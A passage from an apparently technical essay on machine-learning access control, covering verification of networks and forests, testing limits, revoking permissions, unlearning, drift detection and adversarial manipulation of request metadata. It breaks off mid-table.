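But it's weaker than a proof. The rule for teaching assistants doesn't contradict the rule for students, and a forest could reproduce both perfectly without anyone noticing that together they let students read other departments' documents. The complaint about test cases also doesn't apply to tools like Cedar's, because the solver finds the failing request itself. Cedar's tools also translate policies into formulas automatically, but only because Cedar's designers restricted the language.

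### The same question for a neural network

A neural network is also a fixed mathematical function, so one can ask a solver the same question about it. The inputs are columns of ones and zeros that describe the student and the document. The solver searches for inputs that raise the network's probability for "read" above the decision threshold. It must set the "student" and "document" columns to 1 and choose one department for the student and a different one for the document, but it may choose any values for the remaining metadata.

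Most of the arithmetic in a typical network is simple addition and multiplication. The difficulty comes from its ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that for a computer science student who asks for a history document, the network's score depends on one other metadata value, a, which lies between 0 and 1:

score = −0.5 + 0.4 × max(0, 2a − 1) + 0.4 × max(0, 1 − 2a).

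The network grants the request if the score is above 0.

A solver-based method considers two cases for each unit, on and off. Both units can't be on, because 2a − 1 and 1 − 2a can't both be positive. If only one is on, the score is at most −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. If both are off, the score is −0.5. The network therefore denies the request for every value of a. If both weights were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the solver would find a counterexample at a = 1, where the score is 0.1. The method is exact, but a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and a solver can't always rule out enough of them early.

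A bound-based method instead calculates a range for each unit and carries the ranges forward. In the example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at most −0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.3. This is above 0, so the method can't prove that the network always denies the request, even though it does. The bound is too loose because the calculation ignores that the two units can't both be on. Splitting the problem at a = 0.5 fixes this. In each half, one of the units is always 0, so the upper bound falls to −0.1, which completes the proof. Branch and bound combines splitting and bounding in this way. The better tools track linear formulas instead of ranges, which gives tighter bounds and requires less splitting.

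Every input in a real access request is 0 or 1, so a solver can ignore the values in between. A bound-based tool usually checks those values as well, including inputs that describe a student as 40% in computer science and 60% in history. If the tool proves that the network denies every input in this range, the property also holds for real requests. But if it finds a counterexample with fractional values, that counterexample may not correspond to anyone who could exist.

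### Why the problem is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The reason is that a network can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where each variable is 0 or 1. The unit

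max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A puzzle with 400 such conditions needs 400 units, and the network can output 1 minus their sum. Asking whether the output can ever reach 1 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a famously hard problem called 3-SAT.

Explicit policies can encode the same puzzles. An administrator could permit every request and add one forbid rule for each condition, such as "deny if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1". Any request that no rule forbids would be a solution to the puzzle. So in the worst case, an explicit policy of this sort is no easier to verify than a network.

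The difference comes from the kinds of rules people tend to write and the kinds of networks training tends to produce. A written rule usually uses only a few attributes, and a solver can often check each rule separately. For the rule about students, the solver can ignore everything except the title, type and departments. In a trained network, nearly every input has some effect on nearly every unit, so the solver has to show that no combination of join dates, locations and past accesses results in a grant.

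### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The best tools mostly combined bounds with branching and ran on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the problem sets.

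| Problem set | Parameters in the network | What each problem covers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every possible state, with 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| Logic puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | Every possible input, with 2 to 100 inputs | 100 of 100 |

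The largest network was among those with a perfect result, so size alone isn't the obstacle. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify for their size, although the transformer problem set excluded the easiest cases and had a limit of only 100 seconds for each of the rest.

The third column matters more for access control. A proof about small changes to one image is like a proof that the system would still deny one particular request if the student's record were slightly different. The university's property covers every student, every document and every combination of other metadata. Among networks that do a practical job, the control systems have the proofs closest to this kind, but they have at most six inputs. DLBAC's network could have 320 inputs, from 16 metadata fields of up to 20 values each.

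The logic puzzles are more hopeful, because each one covers the entire range of up to 100 inputs and three tools solved them all. But the puzzles use artificial networks with one hidden layer, whereas DLBAC's networks had 8 or 50 layers. None of the 25 problem sets involved access control, so it's unclear whether current tools could prove the university's property for a network like DLBAC's. Testing this would be fairly easy, since the network and its synthetic data are small by the competition's standards.

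Verification tools also make mistakes. Each of the 50 problems in one set had a carefully hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof was wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A university that relied on a proof would want to leave a margin around the decision threshold and probably confirm the result with a second tool.

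*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh competition for July 2026 in Lisbon. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Decision trees and forests

A single decision tree is easy to verify. A program can check whether a forbidden request could reach any leaf that grants access. The tree that Nobi and colleagues trained to imitate DLBAC has at most 256 leaves, so a computer could check it in almost no time. However, a proof about that tree wouldn't apply to the network it imitates, because the two might decide forbidden requests differently.

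A random forest, such as the one in EPDE-ML, is harder to verify because the decision depends on votes from many trees. A forest of 100 trees with 256 leaves each has up to 256¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most of these are impossible because their conditions conflict. For example, one tree's leaf can require the computer science department while another's requires the history department. A solver can take advantage of this when given one variable for each leaf, a constraint that every request reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the requirement that enough of those leaves vote to grant.

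In the worst case, verifying a forest is still as hard as verifying a neural network. One can encode a logic puzzle as a forest by building a small tree for each condition in the puzzle. Each tree votes to grant a request if its condition is true. One then adds just enough trees that always vote to deny, so that the forest grants a request only if all the other trees vote to grant it. Any request the forest grants is then a solution to the puzzle. Real forests don't usually look like this, and a small forest with shallow trees may be practical to verify.

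### Models that are monotone by design

Designers can also build some guarantees into a model. A model is monotone in an input if raising that input can only move the output in one direction or leave it unchanged. A hospital might require that completing privacy training never causes anyone to lose access, or that marking a file as more sensitive never gives anyone access to it.

If training forbids negative weights on every path from an input to a neural network's output, and the network uses functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, then raising that input can't lower the output. For an input that should only reduce access, such as sensitivity, the designer reverses its sign first. Gradient boosting libraries, including XGBoost and CatBoost, offer a similar option for trees and reject any split that would violate the constraint. Every model trained this way has this guarantee, so the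 designer doesn't need a solver to prove it afterwards.

Monotonicity can also shorten other proofs. If a model is monotonic in clearance and denies a request from someone with the highest clearance, it will deny the same request from anyone with a lower clearance and otherwise identical records. One run of the model therefore proves the denial for every clearance level.

But the guarantee only covers how decisions on different requests compare. In the oil factory that Chhetri and colleagues describe, a rise in the threat level would never cause a monotone model to grant access to the boiler room. The model could still grant access at both threat levels, which the factory wants to avoid. Monotonicity also requires an order, and departments don't have one, so it can't establish that students never read other departments' documents. The restrictions may also reduce accuracy if the permissions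 in the training data don't follow the required pattern.

An ordinary network's monotonicity has to be verified, like any other property. VNN-COMP included monotonicity problems for networks that estimate the size of database query results and networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out.

### Checking every request

If the number of possible requests is small enough, such as the 20.25 million user-resource pairs in DLBAC's synthetic dataset, an organisation can run the model on all of them. If the model denies every request from a student for another department's document, this proves that it cannot permit one for the current users and resources. This method needs no solver and works for any model, however complicated.

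The proof no longer holds once the records change. A new student adds 4,500 pairs, one for each resource, which would take about eight seconds to check at the speed Chhetri and colleagues measured on a Raspberry Pi. An organisation could therefore run the check before each new or altered record takes effect. With millions of users and millions of resources, or a much slower model such as a large language model, the check would take a lot of computing time.

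It isn't possible to do the same for every user and resource that might ever exist. Sixteen fields with 20 possible values each allow

20¹⁶ ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁰

combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 21,000 years. Restricting the check to students, documents and pairs of different departments still leaves 12 other fields free, and about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The written rule avoids this problem because it doesn't mention those 12 fields.

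The number of possible inputs depends heavily on how many values each field has. If all 16 fields had only six values, the minimum in the synthetic data, there would be about 2.8 × 10¹² combinations, and a computer that checked a million per second would finish in 33 days. An organisation that wanted to check its model completely might therefore give it fewer and coarser inputs, although this would remove some of the detail that was supposed to make the model better than rules.

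### What testing can support

When an organisation can't check everything, it can test a random sample. Suppose it draws n requests that deserve a denial and the model denies them all. If the model's false grant rate were p, the chance of seeing no false grants would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the organisation needs

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free tests has to be about three times the reciprocal of the rate. If the model makes a single false grant during the tests, the organisation needs about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

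DLBAC's synthetic dataset has roughly 20 million pairs without access, so a false grant rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow about 2,000 false grants for each operation. Supporting a rate below 1 in 20 million would take about 60 million random tests, which is more than checking every pair once.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the requests the organisation cares about. Thirty thousand requests from last year's log are weak evidence about how the model will treat a department that joined this year, and even weaker evidence about how it will treat an intruder who deliberately looks for a mistake. If the model wrongly grants one request in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who searches systematically may find it. A proof covers that request as well as the common ones.

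Testing has an advantage over proof because it can exercise the whole system. It can reveal that the enforcement point ignores the decision or that the database supplies the wrong department, faults that don't appear in a formula about the policy. Cedar's designers therefore used both methods.

### The property has to come from somewhere

Verifying a model requires stating what it must never do. A statement such as "No student may read another department's documents" is itself a rule, and it uses the same attributes as an explicit policy. An organisation that adopted a learned model to avoid writing rules would still have to write some of them as the specification.

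Writing these prohibitions is still less work than writing a full policy, because the organisation could write ten or twenty for the most serious cases and leave thousands of ordinary decisions to the model. But the proof covers only those prohibitions. If nobody thinks to write that contractors must not see payroll records, the model can grant that access and still pass every check. Proofs about explicit policies have the same limit, but an administrator can at least read the rules and notice a problem that no formal property covers.

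Proving that a model can never permit something also requires some of the attribute work that using raw metadata avoided. Such a model might receive a person's join date, building and access history but nothing that records whether they are a student. The property then can't refer to students, because no combination of inputs definitely identifies one. Somebody has to define that attribute, keep it accurate and connect it to the model's inputs. An organisation that has done this could instead enforce the prohibition with a written rule that overrides the model, without proving anything about the network.

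## Revoking permissions and keeping up with change

A proof about a policy or a model holds only until somebody changes that policy or model, and organisations change their permissions often. Some changes are deliberate, such as revoking student1's permission to read document1. The right permissions also drift without anyone deciding to change them, as departments merge, the university buys new software and staff take on different duties. An administrator making a deliberate change already knows the right answer and has to get the system to give it, but with drift, somebody first has to notice that the system's answers are wrong.

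### Revoking one permission in a written policy

With an access control list, the administrator only has to delete student1's entry, and no other decision depends on it.

Revoking one user's access takes more thought when a rule grants it. If student1 can read document1 because a rule lets every computer science student read it, deleting the rule would remove access for all of them. Changing student1's recorded department would make the record false and could affect other rules. In a language such as Cedar, the administrator can instead add a forbid policy that names student1, document1 and the read operation. This policy overrides any policy that permits the request and doesn't affect other requests. If the language only has rules that grant access, the administrator has to find every rule that grants student1 this access and add an exception to each, since any rule they miss will still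 grant it.

A revocation may also take effect late, for example because the enforcement point caches recent decisions or because student1 already has the document open. These delays can also occur when a learned model makes the decisions.

### Changing a model's weights or trees

Each weight in a neural network affects decisions about many users, so changing one decision can change others. For example, a very small model could add a constant of −1 to the weights that apply to a user and grant access to one document if the total is above 0. Its weights are 1 for "student", 1 for "cs", 0.2 for "history" and 0.5 for each joining year.

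The administrator now trains the model on one new example, a denial for student1. In this kind of model, training lowers the constant and all the weights that apply to student1 by the same amount. Lowering each of these four numbers by 0.4 is enough to deny the request.

| User | Weights that apply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| student1 | student, cs, joined 2023 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
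| student2 | student, cs, joined 2024 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| student3 | student, history, joined 2024 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Student3 has lost access as well, despite being in a different department and having joined in a different year.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on new examples. It can overwrite much of what the model had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples in with the new ones. If the administrator also includes student2 and student3 with their existing grants, training can find a change that fits all three, such as lowering the weight for "joined 2023" from 0.5 to −1.1. Student1's score is again −0.1, and the other two keep their original scores. But everyone else who joined in 2023 loses 1.6 points, and training will correct this only if the replayed examples include some of those people.

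Replay also requires the organisation to keep its old training tuples and correct them. If student1's old tuple still records a grant, replaying it will push the score back up. If another student has identical metadata to student1, the model cannot distinguish them, whatever its weights, whereas a written exception can name student1.

The organisation could retrain the model from scratch on the corrected tuples. This takes longer, and because training starts from random weights, some borderline decisions may change even though nobody changed the relevant tuples.

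In a decision tree, student1's request may reach the same leaf as requests from 40 other people. Changing the leaf's decision would deny all of them, so the tree needs another question that separates student1 from the rest. Revocation is harder in a random forest because the trees vote on each request. If 80 of 100 trees vote to grant student1's request, an administrator would have to add at least 61 trees that all vote to deny it before the decision changes. Retraining the whole forest may not revoke the access. Each tree is usually trained on a random sample of the tuples, which omits any particular tuple about 37% of the time. Trees trained without the revocation base their votes on users similar to student1, most of whom still have access.

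### Eighteen changes to a simulated organisation

Nobi and colleagues tested these methods in a second 2022 paper, *Administration of Machine Learning Based Access Control*. They compared random forests with a ResNet on one simulated system, using eighteen change requests.

The random forests learned between 40% and 80% of the requested changes when retrained, and between 40% and 70% when extended. They preserved over 99% of the other permissions. With replay, the ResNet learned 96% to 99% of the requested changes and preserved over 99% of the other permissions, but it preserved less than 90% without replay. Nobi and colleagues conclude in their later review that neural networks adapt better to incremental changes than random forests do.

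Replay made a large difference. The forests' results also show why preserving other permissions is a poor measure by itself, since a model that ignored every request would preserve all of them.

Nobi and colleagues report that the simulated system has 12,690 authorization tuples. A 1% error rate across all of them would mean errors in about 127 tuples, and a 10% rate would mean errors in about 1,269. Each tuple has four operations, so if the percentages count individual operations, 1% would be about 508 wrong decisions.

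The updates may not have caused all of these errors, because the model also made mistakes before it was updated. Suppose it was wrong about 60 tuples before an update and 120 afterwards. The update might have broken 60 decisions, or it might have corrected 30 and broken 90. To find out, an organisation has to compare the two models decision by decision. This comparison matters more as updates accumulate. If each daily update made only ten unrequested changes to permissions, there would be about 3,650 such changes in a year, although some would cancel out.

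The tuples also cover only about 0.05% of the system's 27.6 million pairs of users and resources. An update could preserve every decision on the tuples and still give people access to resources they had no connection with. If it did so for one pair in 10,000, it would create about 2,750 new false grants. An organisation could run both versions of the model on every pair and list the differences, much as Margrave does for two versions of a policy. Somebody would then have to review the list, and correcting any errors would require another update.

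### Why a revocation has to be certain

A success rate of 96% to 99% might be acceptable for new grants, because if the model fails to learn one, the employee can't open the file, complains, and gets help. But when a revocation fails, Student1 has no reason to report it, and the administrator who requested the revocation believes the access is gone.

Revocations also often concern people the organisation has a particular reason to keep out. When somebody leaves, the organisation can disable their account, so the access decision hardly matters. The difficult cases are people who stay, such as an auditor who moves into the department they used to audit, or a doctor whose relative becomes a patient. If each revocation independently had a 97% chance of working, an organisation that made 50 would have about a 22% chance that all of them worked.

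The administrator can check each revocation by testing whether the model still grants the request, but a revocation that passes once may not last. An update might lower the probability for student1 from 0.93 to 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5, and the next update or a small change to student1's metadata could raise it above the threshold again. The organisation would have to keep the denial in its training data and repeat the check after every update, or put student1 on a deny list that the system checks before using the model.

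In an explicit policy, a forbid rule for student1 stays in force until somebody removes it, and unrelated changes to the policy can't weaken it.

### Removing records from a trained model

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training records from a model without fully retraining it. Much of the interest comes from privacy law, which can give people the right to have their data deleted. Exact unlearning produces the same model as retraining without those records, while approximate unlearning produces a similar one. Certified unlearning includes a proof of how similar the results are. A common definition requires that, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 10%at most.

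*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) showed how to do exact unlearning in a forest. Its trees store counts of the training records at each question. When somebody deletes a record, the program updates the counts and rebuilds only the parts of the tree where a different question would now be better. Some questions in the upper levels are random, so those levels depend less on the data and seldom need rebuilding. Because of the stored counts, the forest and its data took between 8 and 17 times as much memory as an ordinary forest and its data on five datasets. *DynFrs*, a later framework, aims to overcome the difficulties of using earlier forest-unlearning methods in practice.

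Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen applied machine unlearning to access control in *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning* (2023). They extended the work in *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration* (2025), which tests exact and approximate unlearning on Amazon's Kaggle data. They report that unlearning was effective and secure for reverting to an earlier policy and for correcting vulnerabilities that appear while a model is in use. They treat the model as a complement to hand-written policies, so an occasional failure is less serious than it would be if the model decided alone.

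Unlearning suits cases where the training data contained something it shouldn't have. If a supervisor approved 200 requests by mistake last week, or an attacker planted records, the organisation can unlearn those entries and get roughly the model it would have had without them.

Revoking a correct permission takes more than removing it from the training data. Suppose student1 is one of 50 similar students who can all read document1. If the organisation removes student1's tuple, the model still learns from the other 49 and will very probably still grant student1's request. Even a perfect certificate of unlearning would only prove that the model behaves as if it had never seen student1's permission. The administrator needs the model to deny the request, so the training data have to include a denial. The Kaggle data contain no later revocations of approved access, so they can't directly show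 how well unlearning would work when an organisation withdraws access from real employees.

### When the organisation changes

Drift can come from new inputs or from new correct answers. Suppose the university opens a robotics department. DLBAC's encoding for the synthetic data has one column for each known value, so robotics has no column. Until somebody adds one and trains the network on examples, it either can't process the new value or receives zeros in every department column. New resources raise a similar problem because the model has no past decisions about them to learn from.

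The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. A receptionist might take over billing and need the payment records without any change to her title, department or location. Or the hospital might decide that cardiology nurses should no longer see psychiatric notes. No metadata would change, so the model would continue to grant the nurses access.

A reorganisation can change users' attributes and their permissions at the same time. If the history and classics departments merge, students appear under a new department name and should gain access to some documents that used to be off limits to them. If a model was trained before the merger, its training data contains no examples of either change.

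An explicit policy can also fail during a reorganisation, and how it fails depends on whether the rule permits or forbids access. Suppose the personnel office renames "contractor" to "external worker". A rule that permits contractors to enter the building stops matching, and somebody complains within an hour. A rule that forbids contractors from seeing payroll records also stops matching, and if a broader rule lets all finance staff see them, the contractors in finance gain access without anybody noticing.

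### Models that learn from their own decisions

Regular retraining can solve this only if the organisation has a suitable source of new data. Once a model decides requests, the access log contains the model's own decisions, and an organisation that trains on this log treats them as correct answers.

Suppose a model grants 5% of the requests it should deny. Users complain about false denials, so supervisors correct those, but nobody corrects the false grants. Each year the organisation retrains the model on the log. Each new model keeps the old false grants, because the log records them as correct, and also grants 1% of the requests that the previous model correctly denied. After ten years the false grant rate would be about 14%. But if the organisation compared each new model with the log, it would measure a rate of only about 1% every year.

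False denials can persist in a similar way if people give up. If the model always denies requests from a small department, its staff may ask a colleague elsewhere to open the files for them. The log will then contain more denials, or no requests from the department, and no evidence that the access would have been useful.

An organisation can limit this by recording who or what made each decision and training only on decisions that a person made or reviewed. Such decisions become scarcer as the model takes over more work, so the organisation could send a random sample of requests to supervisors to keep up the supply. The sample should include requests that the model is confident about, since otherwise no person would label its confident mistakes.

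### Noticing drift

The easiest method is to compare the current metadata with the training data, which requires no correct answers. One common measure, the population stability index, adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

for each category. If three departments made 50%, 40% and 10% of requests in the training data and now make 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is about 0.27. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The organisation can also watch the share of requests that the model grants. If it jumps from 90% to 97% in a week, somebody should find out why.

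These checks can raise false alarms, because a growing department may make many more requests without its permissions changing. They can also miss serious drift. If the receptionist's duties change but her metadata and requests don't, every measure of the inputs stays the same.

Measuring the model's errors directly would catch such cases, but this requires knowing the correct decisions, which often become known late or never. Users quickly complain about false denials, but a false grant may go unnoticed until the next access review or until somebody misuses it. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that US companies take an average of 206 days to detect a data breach.

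Reviewing a sample of grants helps detect a rise in errors sooner, but when errors are rare the sample must be large. Suppose the share of wrong grants rises from 1% to 2%. Reviewers who check 200 grants a month would expect to find two mistakes a month before the rise and four after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 grants they would expect 20 and 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but at 200 a month they would need ten months to review that many.

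### P-DIFF and the order of events

P-DIFF, the monitoring system by Xiang and colleagues, uses a learned model to detect changes in the access decisions of an ordinary system. In a large website, the web server, application, database and file system may all restrict access, and different teams may manage them, so nobody has a single list of changes. P-DIFF learns from the web server's log, which records the combined result for each request.

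An ordinary decision tree doesn't use the time of each request. If an administrator closes access to a folder halfway through the log, the folder's leaf contains half grants and half denials, which matches neither the old rule nor the new one. P-DIFF's time-changing decision tree stores the results at each leaf in time order, so it can record that the folder was open until May and closed afterwards.

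P-DIFF decides where to split the tree by counting how often the result changes. If y is 1 for a grant and 0 for a denial, the count for n requests in time order is

|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|.

Suppose the system denies requests for document1 and document2, then later grants both. With 0 for a denial and 1 for a grant, the combined sequence is 0, 0, 1, 1, which has one change. Giving each document its own leaf would produce two sequences of 0, 1, with two changes in total, so P-DIFF keeps the documents together and infers that somebody opened the whole folder. If the system instead denies and then grants document1, and later does the same for document2, the combined sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, which has three changes. Separate leaves have only two in total, so P-DIFF splits the documents and infers two separate changes. The usual measures for splitting a tree can't distinguish these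 cases, because half the results in every group are grants.

When a new request contradicts the latest rule in the tree, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to confirm that the change was intended. By default, it does this only when the system grants access it used to deny, since users will report lost access themselves. It also reports a request as unknown if the request contains a value that has not appeared before.

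Xiang and colleagues trained P-DIFF on the first 70% of the period covered by each of five logs and tested it on the rest. It found 93 of 99 policy changes and raised 12 false alarms. The Wikipedia result is the most convincing, because Wikipedia publishes its real changes to page protection. P-DIFF found all 25 without a false alarm, in a test period of 4.2 days with 111 million requests. The other four organisations had no record of their policy changes, so the researchers kept the real requests, made up random policy changes, and replaced the logged results with the ones those changes would have produced. P-DIFF found 68 of these 74 changes. These four tests show that P-DIFF can handle real patterns of requests, but real administrators may change policies in less tidy ways than the made-up changes did.

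Another experiment used three months of logs from a research centre and a university's course websites to predict the results for the following month. P-DIFF's tree had a precision of 0.997 and an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.83 and 0.80 for an ordinary decision tree. If precision refers to grants, as it usually does, the system denied about 17% of the requests that the ordinary tree granted. The gap was wider when the training months contained more policy changes. An organisation that trains a classifier on several years of decisions without regard to their dates would probably have a similar problem.

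This seems to be the closest thing to a test of learned access decisions on time-ordered data, and the results in those two logs were also synthetic. Apparently no one has published a test in which a model such as DLBAC learned from an organisation's real permissions in one year and then decided that organisation's requests in the next. Amazon's UCI records show when people gained and lost access, so somebody could attempt part of such a test.

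The research centre's log includes one real disruption, in November, when its website moved to another server and gained many new pages. P-DIFF's tree did no better than the ordinary one that month because it had no information about the new pages. After it had trained on the new requests, its precision and true grant rate both rose back above 0.9. The tree could recover because the website's own settings had decided those requests. If the tree had been the decision maker, the log would have contained only its own guesses about the new pages.

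### Stale rules and accumulated privileges

An explicit policy does what its rules require, but administrators under pressure can write the wrong rules. When a user complains about a denial, the quickest solution may be to open a whole folder instead of one file. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Xu and colleagues on how administrators resolve such complaints. In that study, 38.1% of the changes gave people more access than intended and created a vulnerability. At that rate, an organisation that resolved ten complaints a week would make about 200 such mistakes a year.

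A serious point in favour of learned decision models is that an administrator changing one can specify one user, one resource and one operation without having to find a rule that covers them. But the administrator can still request too much access, and a model that learns from the new tuple may also extend access to similar users. The model's 96% to 99% is how often it did what Nobi and colleagues asked, whereas the administrators' 38.1% is how often the request itself was too broad.

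Privileges also accumulate when nobody makes a mistake. An employee who changes jobs within a company four times may keep the permissions from each job, because every new manager adds what is missing and no one removes what is no longer needed. Attribute rules avoid some of this, since a change of department ends the access that depended on the old one. But exceptions for individuals and rules for projects that finished years ago stay in place.

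Machine learning can help with this maintenance while access decisions still follow a written policy. PAMMELA, by Gumma, Mitra and colleagues, trains a classifier on an organisation's existing attribute rules and uses it to propose rules for new access requests. The organisation can then extend its policy after a reorganisation instead of deriving it again. ML-AC, by Argento and colleagues (2018), profiles how often people access data, from where and how much, and tightens the rules when their behaviour looks abnormal. According to Nobi and colleagues' review, it also looks for new clusters of behaviour, which may mean that people's duties have changed. Argento and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. An automatic rule change can be wrong, but an administrator can see which rule changed and restore the old version.

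The organisation can also use the access log to find and remove permissions that nobody has used for a year. This method is crude because some legitimate access is rare. Xiang and colleagues found private resources that people opened only once a month, and an accountant may need last year's tax files only in April. But a mistaken removal causes a complaint and is easy to reverse. An organisation using a learned model would have to train it to deny each unused permission without affecting the others.

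## Manipulated attributes and corrupted training records

When a receptionist takes over billing and nobody updates her records, the metadata stops matching the right decision. A requester can also cause such a mismatch deliberately. Researchers call a request an adversarial input if someone has altered its values to change a model's decision. An attacker can also corrupt the records a model learns from.

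### What a requester can change

Suppose the university's decision point uses three facts about student1, a computer science student, when student1 asks for a history document.

| Field | Source | How student1 could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Research interests | The student's own profile | Edit the profile, which takes a minute |
| Visits to the history department's public catalogue | An access log | Visit the catalogue, at a minute per visit |
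| Department | The registrar's database | Break into the database or persuade a member of staff to alter it |

The log is hard to protect because student1 doesn't have to forge entries. Student1 can make real visits just to influence the model, and the log will record them accurately. Nobi and colleagues suggest past accesses as one kind of metadata for DLBAC. The threat also depends on who makes the request, since someone in the registrar's office might be able to change a recorded department in a minute too.

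### A definition of robustness

If student1 really transfers to history, the registrar updates the record and the university should grant the request. If student1 forges the transfer, the university should still deny the request. Robustness concerns the second case, where the correct decision stays the same even though the record has changed.

A decision maker is robust if no affordable change to the metadata turns a correct denial into a grant. For a model that correctly denies a request with metadata x, this means that

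p(x′) ≤ t for every x′ in F(x) with c(x, x′) ≤ B.

Here p is the model's probability of a grant and t is the decision threshold. F(x) is the set of records the requester could feasibly produce, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′, and B is the requester's budget. An explicit policy is robust in the same sense if it denies every feasible x′ within the budget. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) states the attacker's side of this problem, which is to find a feasible change within the budget that makes the model err.

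Research on image attacks usually limits how much the pixels can change, because the attacker wants people not to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that cost is a better limit for tables. A change from "computer science" to "history" has no meaningful size, and student1 cares about what it costs. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change, since student1 can add visits to the log but can't delete them.

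An organisation won't know these costs exactly, but it only needs a lower bound. If the model is robust when a forged department costs £1,000, it is also robust when the real cost is £5,000. An attacker's budget depends on the potential gain, and attackers will spend more to reach a payroll database than a lecture handout. Kireev and colleagues found that a defence that treats all attacks as equally valuable can make a model less robust against attackers who pursue the valuable ones.

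Quick changes can add up, as in this small hypothetical model. The score starts at −1. The model adds 0.6 if the student's interests include history, 0.1 for each catalogue visit up to five, and 1.5 if the student's department is history. It grants the request if the total is above 0. Student1 initially scores −1. Editing the profile raises the score to −0.4, and five visits raise it to 0.1, so the model grants the request. These changes take six minutes in total, so the model is robust to five minutes of manipulation but not to six.

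### How rules and models fail

The rule requires a student's department to match the document's. It doesn't use research interests or catalogue visits, so neither can help student1, who could defeat a rule based on research interests within a minute. But if student1 manages to forge the department, the rule grants access to every history document that students may read.

An attacker only has to satisfy one rule that grants the request, so a policy with thousands of rules may be only as secure as its weakest rule. However, the organisation can list and protect the attributes that the rules use.

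Any field a model reads may affect its decisions, including fields that nobody thought of as security information. Replacing two of DLBAC's 16 fields reversed about a third of its denials, although one of the two was a resource field, which a requester usually can't edit.

### An attack on two simulated systems

In 2022 Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu studied whether a user could make a learned model give wrong access decisions by altering metadata. They trained ResNet models for two simulated systems and assumed the attacker knew the model completely. When the attacker could alter all fields equally easily, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on one system and more than 98% on the other. When the researchers penalised changes to protected fields, the success rates averaged 75% and 79%.

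The researchers didn't attack a rule-based system, so the first pair of figures doesn't show that models are weaker than rules. An attacker who knows a written policy and can alter every user attribute can often copy the attributes of a permitted user, and might gain access nearly every time.

The second pair is closer to a real threat, but a penalty still lets the attacker change a protected field if the change helps enough. A student with no access to the registrar's database might succeed much less often. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu inferred how well protected each field was from correlations in the data, whereas a real organisation would look at who can edit it. They also treated categories as continuous numbers, so an attack could change a department's code from 3 to 3.4, a value that no real record contains.

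A more useful experiment would keep the protected fields completely fixed, allow only real category values, and run the same attack on a model and a written policy. The model could do much better than 75%, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Realistic changes to other kinds of records

Research on other tabular data suggests that requiring valid records doesn't eliminate these attacks. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a CatBoost model that uses four fields to detect attacks in network traffic. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 records correctly. The most effective method of altering the records, which kept categories valid and limited the size of numerical changes, reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

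Silva and colleagues combined their measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model averaged 65, which they class as robust, across several attack methods suited to tabular data. It scored 13 against the most effective method for each goal. The lower score is more relevant to security because an attacker can choose the method.

They also tried methods designed for images, without adapting them to tables. Some of the altered records had values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. After they discounted these impossible records, the model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. A tester who used only those methods might conclude that the model was safe. Even the valid records may not all match traffic that an attacker could produce.

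In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked models on three other datasets, using changes that satisfied each dataset's constraints. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of records in the class of interest that each classified correctly before and after the strongest attack.

| Model | Credit requests | Phishing addresses | Hospital patients |
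|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
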